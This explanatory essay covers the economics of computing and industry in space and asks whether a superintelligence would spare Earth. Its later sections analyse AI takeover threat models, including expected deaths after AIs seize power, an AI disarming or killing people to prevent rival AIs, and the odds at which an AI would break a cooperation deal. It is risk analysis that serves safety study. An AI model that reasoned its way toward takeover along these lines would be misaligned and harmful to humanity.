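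Independent estimates of when orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground differ widely. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an essay from Forethought, puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram and calculates that if it fell to around $50, orbital power would be cheaper than any current source on Earth. The essay predicts that orbital data centres will matter little before 2030, but will match the cost of today's ground data centres within three to five years if Starship's development stays on schedule. Nishball and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expect orbital and ground costs to match in the late 2030s. The consulting firm BCG estimates that computing in orbit would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and still about 1.5 times as much in a decade.

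*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that data centers in orbit would need more than cheap launches to serve ordinary users on the ground. The satellites would also have to be light, long-lived and busy most of the time, and exchange little data with Earth. Launching and building them would have to cost no more than a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per kilogram.

Nobody has yet run a large data centre in orbit, so all these figures are forecasts. In all of them, launch prices have to fall a long way. A superintelligence might lower them sooner by designing better rockets, but it could also make power on Earth cheaper.

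### Cooling, radiation and repair

Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to cool its computers by radiating the heat. A flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two faces. A 175-kilowatt satellite would therefore need about 140 square metres of radiator, and somewhat more to allow for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Its solar panels would cover around 650 square metres, so cooling would need less area than generating power.

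The weight of the radiators matters more. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so shedding 175 kilowatts would take more than 13 tonnes of radiators. Forethought estimates that lightweight carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 0.5 and 1 tonne. Cooling equipment would then make up only 2 to 5% of the cost of an orbital data centre. Engineers have tested suitable materials, but nobody has flown such radiators on the scale required.

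To test the effect of radiation, Google's researchers put a TPU chip in a proton beam. They expect a chip to absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years in orbit behind shielding. The tested chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but the chip kept passing other tests up to 15,000. Radiation would cause an undetected error in about one in three million answers if the chip produced one answer a second. This is probably acceptable for running a finished model. The researchers are less sure about training, in which a single error could affect all later calculations.

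Repair is a harder problem, because technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do on the ground. Each dead chip also wastes its share of the solar panels and radiators. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that these failures would require perhaps 38% more solar panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years. An AI with capable repair robots could avoid needing much of this extra equipment, though the robots and spare parts would also need launching.

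Operators must also burn up old satellites in the atmosphere, so their metals would not be recycled. The FCC refused to exempt SpaceX from this rule, according to UA.News' *SpaceX could launch $19 billion in chips annually*. Astronomers complain that people could see the satellites from their own gardens, according to CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026). Losing a dark sky harms people even though it has no market price.

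### Which shortages would orbit relieve?

Google mainly wants more energy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect demand for AI to keep growing, and the Sun produces more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's power stations. Using less land and water would be a further benefit. SpaceX also wants to avoid waiting for grid connections, zoning decisions and building permits, which have recently delayed data centres in Texas and elsewhere.

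Companies also need permission to operate in orbit. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's Starmind, and the FCC approved a maximum altitude about half as high as SpaceX had requested. But one licence can cover a million satellites, whereas a company building on the ground needs separate permission for each site.

Computing in orbit wouldn't relieve the shortage of chips either. Launching one gigawatt of computers a year would take about 4,500 satellites and $19 billion worth of chips, according to UA.News. At that price, even 200 gigawatts a year would take about $3.8 trillion worth of chips, nearly four times what the world was expected to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

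Delaying the use of these chips can cost more than the power to run them. At UA.News's prices, chips that draw a kilowatt cost about $18,000. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, cites an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, so these would lose about $5,500 in their first year of waiting for a grid connection. Launching them on a satellite like Starlink's would cost about $4,100 at $200 per kilogram, but $31,000 at $1,500. At the lower price, avoiding a year's delay would pay for the launch, though not for the satellite.

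This advantage would disappear once power companies caught up with demand for grid connections, which are slow to supply but not fixed in number. The limit on how much heat the Earth can release is a more lasting reason to move computing off the planet.

The best orbits could become crowded. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the band of low orbits with nearly constant sunlight has room for terawatts of computing. That is far more than today's data centres use, but an economy that doubled its computing power every year could fill the band in about a decade. The price of those orbits would then rise, and builders would have to go farther out.

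### Why fast growth would delay investment in space

Orbital data centres could pay for themselves within a few years. Mines and factories farther away would take much longer, which would make them much less attractive investments in a fast-growing economy. If the economy on Earth doubles every year, one unit invested in machines there becomes 1,024 units after ten years. An asteroid mine would have to return at least as much over the same period to be worth the investment. A resource that pays off in ten years would therefore be worth only about a thousandth as much today as it will be then.

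The table shows what 1,000 units of future output are worth today if their owner could instead reinvest at the same rate of growth on Earth.

| Growth on Earth | 1,000 units in 10 years | 1,000 units in 31 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 744 | 400 |
| 18% a year | 191 | 6 |
| Doubling every year | 1 | 0.0000005 |

A rapidly growing AI economy might not leave space until last, because it would soon reach the limits that make space worthwhile. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become serious after about six years, compared with 140 years at 3% growth.

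Suppose an off-world project returns 20 units after ten years for each unit invested. On Earth, investments double every year for six years, and after that heat limits growth to 3% a year. A unit invested on Earth at the start would grow to 72 units in ten years, so the project isn't worth starting yet. A unit invested on Earth at the end of the second year would grow to only 19 units in ten years, so an investor who saw the limit coming would start the project then, four years before growth on Earth slowed.

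An economy growing by 3% a year would start the same project immediately if it knew how to build it. In this example, fast growth delays the project by two years, but the economy would quadruple in that time.

The move into space could then be very quick. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can shift capital between countries by choosing where to reinvest their profits, and that they can do this faster when returns are high. If machines on Earth earned 100% a year and their owners put all the profits into orbit, half of all capital would be there after one year, compared with 20 years if the machines earned 5%.

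Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now account for around 5% of world income. They expect that share to stay low for a long time, but presumably to reach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A sharp rise in the share would be a sign that resources beyond Earth were about to become valuable.

### Taking Mercury apart

The project that returned 20 units had a fixed payoff, but a self-replicating industry in space could keep growing because its machines would use local materials to build more machines. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) compares such a machine to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to build a tree that makes more acorns. The paper assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that a person can do.

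The largest construction project in "Eternity in Six Hours" is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. Mercury, which has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms and contains a lot of iron, would supply the material. Half of that mass would be enough to surround the Sun with reflectors half a millimetre thick. Thinner films on light frames would also work.

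Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for building collectors, and that turning it into collectors takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of solar collectors would supply about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power could lift 33 kilograms of material a second off the planet, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material would be suitable for building collectors, enough for another 670 square kilometres, which could then power the lifting of more material.

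Covering the whole sphere takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres of collectors, or 55 doublings from the first square kilometre. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. If putting the last collectors in place took five more years, the swarm would have doubled about every eight months on average.

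The finished swarm would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, six trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. In less than two days, it could generate as much energy as taking Mercury apart required. It would also shade the Earth unless its builders left gaps.

Such growth would far exceed a discount rate of 100% a year. Doubling every year for 31 years multiplies a quantity by about 2 billion, while the collectors' area would grow by a factor 20 million times larger. This comparison assumes that the last kilowatt is worth as much as the first, which would be true only for an AI with linear utility.

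The length of the project depends more on how long each cycle takes than on how much material each square kilometre supplies. With a tenth as much material per square kilometre, the swarm would take about nine five-year cycles instead of six, but doubling the length of a cycle would double the length of the project. An earlier and much more conservative design by the engineer Robert Freitas, a space probe carrying 500 tonnes of self-replicating machinery, would take 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, 55 doublings would take more than 27,000 years.

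A larger gap in the calculation is that it tracks energy and material but not the factories, launchers and repair machines, which would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years. If these took longer to copy than the collectors, they would limit how fast the project could go. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that the planet's hot core would need cooling as the work exposed it. Their design shows that energy needn't prevent such a project, but the 31-year schedule depends on an industry that nobody has designed.

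### Would profit alone settle the solar system?

Some people who have considered the economics of space settlement doubt that profit alone would drive it. Space holds vast resources, but the fixed cost of reaching them is so large that even a poor site on Earth is almost always a better investment. On this view, the economic case is reasonable for low orbit and perhaps the Moon, but weak for Mars and the asteroids. People might still go there for prestige, science or insurance against a disaster on Earth.

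Experience so far supports doubts about the value of resources beyond Earth. Most profitable satellites handle information, by taking pictures or relaying signals, and no company has made money from mining in space. People in space need air, food and protection from radiation, and most want to be able to come home.

The argument is much weaker for machines, which need neither life support nor a return trip. Fixed costs also matter less as a project grows. If the first mine costs $100 billion to set up, the setup adds $100,000 to the cost of each kilogram of metal when the mine produces 1,000 tonnes, but only ten cents per kilogram when it produces a billion tonnes. Today's economy has no use for a billion tonnes of metal in space, but an economy that could not release any more heat on Earth might.

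Expansion into space could begin before production there is as efficient as on Earth. Trammell and Patel note that new technology may let capital be productive in space, where no country has jurisdiction. Owners could then move machines there to escape taxes, even if the same machines would produce more on Earth. Rival states or AIs might also hurry to claim the best places before anyone could use them profitably.

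### Galaxies going out of reach

Sending probes to other galaxies would take very little energy compared with what a Dyson swarm could supply. Armstrong and Sandberg propose firing them from fixed launchers and using rockets only to slow them down on arrival. Each probe would carry a self-replicating machine weighing about 30 grams, which would land on an asteroid or planet and start building. Probes would fly straight to distant galaxies without stopping on the way, because a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy.

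| Launch speed, as a share of light's | Rocket used to slow down | Bright galaxies within reach | Swarm time needed to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times depend heavily on the machine's weight. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's, the launches would need about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power. Armstrong and Sandberg think a million-year-old civilisation could spare that much energy.

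The number of galaxies within reach is limited because the universe is expanding faster and faster. Sufficiently distant galaxies are receding so quickly that nothing sent from here could ever catch up with them. With the figures that Armstrong and Sandberg use for the expansion, light leaving now could eventually reach galaxies whose present distance is up to about 15.5 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable volume lost each year is about

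3 × 1 / 15,500,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each year of delay would lose one part in five billion of the reachable volume, or roughly one bright galaxy. That is a large amount in absolute terms, but it gives a planner little reason to hurry. Waiting 1,000 years would lose one part in five million of the volume. If the planner used that time to raise the speed of its probes from 80% to 99% of the speed of light, it could reach more than five times as many galaxies.

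These figures depend on current cosmology. Beren (2026) warns in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* that a change in our understanding of the universe's expansion could alter such scenarios dramatically.

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) treats delaying space settlement as a moral loss, because stars are giving off energy that could support people. He estimates that each second of delay in settling our local group of galaxy clusters loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he argues that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Over that time, the expansion of the universe would make only about 0.2% of the reachable volume inaccessible.

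Bostrom's argument gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life now. At any ordinary discount rate, other galaxies are almost worthless today. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, so even at a rate of 0.01% a year, anything that happened there after a probe arrived would be worth less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸ as much today as when it happened. Other galaxies are therefore valuable now only to an agent that hardly discounts the future and has a goal large enough that it could use them.

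### Who would own a galaxy?

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and invested with the right amount of risk, or to their heirs. They propose a high, progressive tax on capital to prevent this. Ownership of galaxies came up in the debate about their essay, not in the essay itself. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi attributes to Patel the view that it would be unacceptable for the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year.

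Zvi wouldn't mind such inequality if everyone could enjoy their $10 million in peace. He thinks the real problem is assuming that human property rights would survive at all. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence and compares relying on legal ownership in such a world to writing a claim in crayon and waving it at the sea. AIs might also end up owning most capital, since they would be better investors than people.

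Even a perfectly law-abiding civilisation would struggle to enforce claims over such distances. An owner on Earth who sent an order to Andromeda would wait at least five million years for a reply. Most galaxies are too far away for a reply ever to arrive. Light can still cover about 15.5 billion light years, and the order and the reply must share that distance, so an owner could hear back only from galaxies now less than about 7.75 billion light years away. Because that is half the maximum distance, those galaxies occupy only an eighth of the reachable volume.

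The owner could never collect rent from the other seven eighths of the galaxies or find out whether the probes sent there had followed their instructions. Whoever chose the probes' goals before launch would control those galaxies. A share in them would be worth something only if the probes had been built to honour it.

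## Would an AI take Earth's resources when space holds more?

A superintelligence that could reach other galaxies might seem to have little reason to fight people over one planet. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave this hopeful argument's main premise in a speech reported by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. He expects AIs to realise that most resources lie in space, outside the "thin film of biosphere" where people live.

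Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light and contains about three millionths of the solar system's mass. Its nights, clouds, gravity and limited capacity to release heat make it a poor site for a very large industry. Earth also has 8 billion inhabitants, some of whom control nuclear weapons, so an AI that took the planet by force might risk a great deal for a tiny gain.

An AI might also want to study life on Earth, since evolution took about four billion years to produce it and nobody knows of another example. But this interest would protect people only until the AI had learned what it wanted to know, and some of the research might harm them.

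### A small price is still a price

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky works out what an AI would give up if it surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a hole for Earth. Earth's share of the sunlight is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

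The comparison shows that the solar system's size is not enough reason for an AI to leave Earth alone. An AI with an unlimited goal would achieve slightly less of it by leaving the hole open, so it would need a reason to do so. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent his money on random $77 purchases, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

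Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The analogy doesn't rule out an AI having such a reason. Arnault has given large sums to charity, and Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted. People would also be asking to keep something they already have. Many who wouldn't give a stranger $77 wouldn't take $77 from him either, but that distinction protects people only if the AI recognises it.

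### What it would cost to leave Earth its light

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ includes only the light that would reach Earth. A real gap in a Dyson swarm might let through much more, because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres wide. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the beam that lights Earth is still about 860,000 kilometres wide. Collectors there would have to leave a gap of that width, and most of the light passing through it would miss Earth. The AI could recover nearly all of that light with more collectors farther out.

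The gap would also have to follow the Earth. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, so they would keep passing through the sunlight headed for Earth, and each would have to turn edge-on as it crossed. A simpler design would leave a permanent ring empty along the plane of Earth's orbit, but it would lose light all the way around the Sun.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
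|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A permanent ring as wide as the Earth, near Earth's distance | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
| A permanent ring at Mercury's distance | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The last three rows assume that no other collectors catch the light that misses Earth. Good engineering would therefore keep the price close to $77, but a careless design could make it millions of times higher.

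Besides blocking sunlight, a Dyson swarm would give off heat, because an AI that uses the Sun's energy also has to get rid of it. If the swarm released all its heat evenly in every direction, Earth would receive as many watts of infrared radiation as it now receives of sunlight. A simple energy balance then gives an average temperature of around 5 °C, which is above freezing, although people who expect a Dyson swarm to kill everyone often say that Earth would freeze in its shadow. Earth would be colder if the AI sent much of the energy farther out before using it. Crops would die either way, since plants can't grow on that kind of infrared.

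If the AI left a gap, Earth would receive both the sunlight and the infrared. By the formula Balbi and Lingam use for waste heat, this would warm the surface by about 70 °C. An AI that wanted to keep people alive on Earth would therefore also have to turn its radiators away from the planet or shield the planet from their heat. This might take few resources, but the AI would have to do it deliberately.

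### Why an AI might use Earth first

A Dyson swarm would come late in the expansion. Earth might be in more danger at the start, when a superintelligence would have its factories, mines and power stations here. The asteroid belt contains enormous amounts of metal, but people still dig mines in Australia because it is much easier to reach. Better rockets would make asteroids easier for an AI to reach, but better machines would also make it easier to mine Australia, and the AI could do both at once.

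Living things contain usable energy too. Someone who argues that an indifferent AI would kill us estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The estimate is close for land. The world's living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, nearly all of it on land. Burning it at 19 megajoules per kilogram would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or 140 megajoules per square metre of land, which is about eight days of sunlight.

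Burning the biosphere would release about as much energy as humanity uses in 33 years. That could be useful to a young industry, though collecting and drying the world's forests would take time and machinery. A finished Dyson swarm would supply the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second, so by then the AI would have little reason to burn the biosphere for fuel.

Protecting the Earth could also slow the AI down. At about 60 times present energy use, waste heat would seriously threaten people, but machines could tolerate roughly seven more doublings. If industry on Earth doubled every month, an AI that ignored people could complete those doublings in seven months. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury averages eight months per doubling. At that rate, seven doublings in space would take 56 months, so sparing people would delay the AI by about four years. If industry in space could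 also double every month, the delay would be close to zero.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Others think a superintelligence would advance so quickly that the delay would be hours or days. Even a four-year delay would put less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range as the universe expands.

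In absolute terms, though, an AI that wanted other galaxies would lose far more from the delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. In a month's delay it would lose about a twelfth of a bright galaxy, or roughly 8 billion stars, while the sunlight Earth receives is less than a billionth of one star's output.

An AI that delays could also fall behind its rivals. If two AIs of equal size both double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third. It stays at a third if they grow at the same rate afterwards. Civilisation as a whole would lose almost nothing from the pause, but the AI that paused would lose a third of its share. Rival AIs might therefore destroy the Earth's climate even if they would all prefer to preserve it, unless they could agree to slow down together.

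### How little would the AI have to care?

Some researchers think an AI would need only a very slight concern for people to spare them, since doing so would use such a small share of its resources. For comparison, people spend far more than a trillionth of world output, about $100 a year, on causes such as protecting endangered species and looking after stray animals. If an AI's preferences were as varied as ours, at least a billionth of them might favour human survival. AI companies also train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which might leave some concern for people even if the training largely failed.

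Someone can accept the argument about slight concern and still expect billions of deaths. Redwood Research gives an 85% chance that AIs that seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that this motive would exist and be strong enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. It still expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, partly because the takeover itself could be violent, and it puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. These figures are guesses from what Redwood Research calls "pretty low-effort notes".

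The argument works best if the AI sets aside a share of its resources for people. A billionth of the reachable galaxies would cover the losses from about five years of delay. The calculation is much less reassuring if the AI instead gives each human life a fixed value. An AI that would lose 8 billion stars from a month's delay would accept the delay to save 8 billion people only if it valued each life at more than about one star.

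A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would give up to 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone. That is far more than the solar system is worth to it, but the AI would accept a delay of only about 40 minutes to spare them, assuming it values distant stars as much as near ones.

Redwood Research also lists cases in which an AI's slight concern for humans would not protect them. An impatient AI might care much more about a month now than about galaxies later. Competing AIs might be unable to accept the delay. An AI might also never get around to helping, as people and companies often neglect easy things they care about only slightly.

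### Slight concern could take many forms

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth as it is. Redwood Research suggests that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans while keeping everyone in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, which could take about a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth's environment would use more than either, though still probably less than a billionth.

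In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that most ways of caring slightly about people would turn out badly for them. As illustrations rather than predictions, they suggest that an AI might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might preserve the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

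They also argue that a small preference would interact with an AI's other preferences. People who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites that torture animals, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to conserve humanity might likewise change us into something it liked better. People's treatment of animals isn't reassuring either, since people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them.

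The researchers who hope an AI would care slightly about humans reply that helping someone usually includes listening when they object. If people tried to help an alien species and the aliens said the proposed help was as bad as death, most people would try something else or leave them alone. An AI could do the same without a complete theory of human values, as long as it cared about what people actually want rather than about an idea of humanity that it could improve.

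This reply is persuasive if the AI's concern resembles ordinary human consideration. Nobody knows whether training would produce that kind of concern. An AI could equally acquire a slight desire to have power over others or to watch its enemies suffer, and a billionth of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to satisfy those desires too.

### Could someone pay the AI to spare us?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them in return for something. Ordinary trade offers little protection, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that what people produce will be worth the resources needed to keep them alive, as MIRI's essay points out.

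An AI spreading through space might also meet aliens who would trade for living humans or stored scans of their brains. Some philosophers also consider acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might simulate AIs that believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the ones that spared them. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have some reason to spare its makers. If doing so meant giving up a billionth of the resources it expected to gain, a one in a million chance of a reward equal to a thousandth of those resources would be just enough to make up for the loss.

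These trades require strangers who care about humans in particular, despite the countless other things they could spend the same resources on. The reader who proposed the example with the stars estimates a 5 to 10% chance that an AI would spare people because of trade with aliens, and about a 1% chance that it would do so because of trade with humans elsewhere. Buyers might also be content with brain scans, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted to keep living on Earth.

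People could make their own agreements with AIs before any AI was powerful enough to take over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to avoid gambles, so that if one turned out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it small amounts to cooperate. People could afford these payments and build a record of making them.

How well offering an AI resources to cooperate works depends on how strongly the AI dislikes risk. Suppose it can have 100 units for certain by cooperating, while attempting a takeover would give it a trillion units if it succeeds and one unit if it fails. An AI whose utility is the logarithm of its resources would attempt the takeover if its chance of success were more than about 17%. An AI whose utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is the number of units it has, would need a chance of more than 99%, because 100 units already give it 99% of the maximum possible utility.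 Even that AI would break the agreement if it were nearly certain to win, so such offers give more protection against weaker AIs than against a superintelligence.

### The costs of conflict

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) points out that constraining a powerful agent is not a new problem. A king who could take everything his subjects own usually leaves them enough to plant next year's crops, because he wants to tax the harvest. An AI would have the same reason for restraint only while people produced more for it than their land and energy could produce without them.

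An AI might also hold back because people could hurt it. A war with a one in a million risk of losing everything wouldn't be worth fighting for a billionth of the AI's future resources. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which people die as a by-product of industrial growth. John Clark Levin thinks this is unlikely because people would fight back as soon as the growth threatened them. To prevent that, the AI would have to disarm nearly everyone almost at once, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

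But people might not notice the danger in time, because the oceans would delay much of the warming while industry kept growing. If they depended on AI for food, power and defence, they might also find it hard to fight back.

Peace with humans would also carry a risk for the AI, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The AI could remove that risk by killing everyone or by watching them. A guard system that used a kilowatt per person would need about 8 terawatts, or one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI with a Dyson swarm could easily supply that, but an AI that had only just escaped human control would find it hard, since 8 terawatts is two fifths of the power humanity now uses.

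An AI would gain the most from taking Earth's resources early on, when it had few others, but people could also do it the most damage then. Later it could easily defeat them, but Earth's resources would add proportionally much less to what it already had. The most dangerous period may come in between, when the AI is strong enough to win but still needs Earth's resources.

### Would AIs want different resources from people?

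The online essay *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* offers a different reason for hope. It predicts that superintelligences will want things people can't understand, which it gives joke names such as "hyperwaffles", and will leave for orbit or the asteroids. The human economy would return to farming, crafts, care and other work that people do for each other, and future generations might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

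Readers of the essay doubted that AIs would leave people the resources they need. As human wants have become more elaborate, people have dug up more of the Earth. An AI would presumably need energy and matter too, even to make hyperwaffles.

One reader imagined an AI blocking the Sun for a year, or even ten, to get enough computing power to learn how to live without the Earth. The essay's author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that separation would fail if an AI ran short of resources before it developed alternatives. The author also accepted that, if the theory is right, people would gain too little from building a superintelligence to justify the risk.

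Ugo Bardi makes a more modest claim in *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with the AI system Claude. He accepts that humans and AIs now compete for land, and compares them to two species of single-celled Paramecium that the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put in one flask with the same food in 1934. One species died out. Bardi expects the competition between humans and AIs to end when AIs find better sources of energy in space. A boundary would then separate the two, like the treeline between forest and grass on a mountain.

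Bardi's version depends on space being a better place than Earth for the next machine an AI builds, not on AIs having strange tastes. Suppose a machine would produce 10 units a year in the best unoccupied places in space and 8 on Earth. An AI with a limited number of machines would put them all in space, even if it didn't care about people. But once it had filled those places and a machine in the next best ones would produce only 5 units, it would start building on Earth.

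Separation could therefore last while machines were scarce and good sites in space were plentiful, which might not be long. An AI that still had few rockets would find it easier to expand on Earth first. Once the period of separation ended, an AI with an unlimited goal would want every remaining site where a machine could return at least the resources used to build it. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, filling the space around the Sun would take only a few decades. Separation would last much longer if AIs stopped growing or if other stars kept offering better sites than Earth.

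### Losing the Earth through ordinary purchases

People could also lose the Earth without war or theft if AIs and their owners outbid them for it. Law-abiding AIs could still buy the land and energy that people need for food. Redwood Research's estimates exclude this possibility because they cover only AIs that seize power rather than buy it.

Power companies could easily outbid farmers for land. American cropland rents for roughly $400 a hectare each year. A solar farm on the same hectare could supply about 100 kilowatts on average, so a power company could match the farmer's rent by paying $4 a year for each kilowatt. American data centres already pay at least $570 a year for each kilowatt they use. Most of that has to cover panels, batteries and power lines, but the power company could outbid the farmer if more than $4 were left over.

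Farmers still have most of their land because today's economy needs only a small area of solar panels. Companies would probably also build solar farms in deserts before using farmland. Barren land covers nearly a fifth of the world's land and could supply about 14 times as much energy as people now use. If energy use doubled every year, solar farms would cover all the barren land within about four years. Converting all the world's cropland would then add about eight times present energy use, which is less than the next year's growth.

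As solar farms replaced crops, food would become more expensive, so the remaining farmers could pay higher rents. The rich could still afford to eat, but the poorest would have to eat less. Landowners might welcome the change, because each would receive a good price. Ireland exported food during the famine of the 1840s because its poor couldn't pay as much for it as buyers abroad.

In a market, space could help people by limiting the price of power on Earth, even if nobody in that market cared about them. If AIs could get another kilowatt in orbit for $2,000 a year, their owners wouldn't pay much more than that for one on the ground. The kilowatt or so needed to make one person's food from electricity would then cost no more than about $2,000 a year, and less if orbital power became cheaper.

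But cheap energy wouldn't be enough for people who had only their wages to live on. If an AI could do someone's job on 100 watts and its hardware cost almost nothing, competition would push that person's wage down to the price of 100 watts. Feeding them would take ten times as much electricity. If electricity became 90% cheaper, their food would too, but competition with the AI would also cut their wage by 90%, so they could still afford only a tenth of the food they needed.

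People would need some income that didn't depend on their work. Feeding everyone from electricity would take about 8 terawatts, less than 1% of the power an economy could use before waste heat became a serious problem. A government could fund this with a small tax on energy, or give each person a permanent right to a kilowatt. If people could sell that right, some would sell it in a bad year and then have no claim on food. A law could let them rent it out for a year at a time but never sell it.
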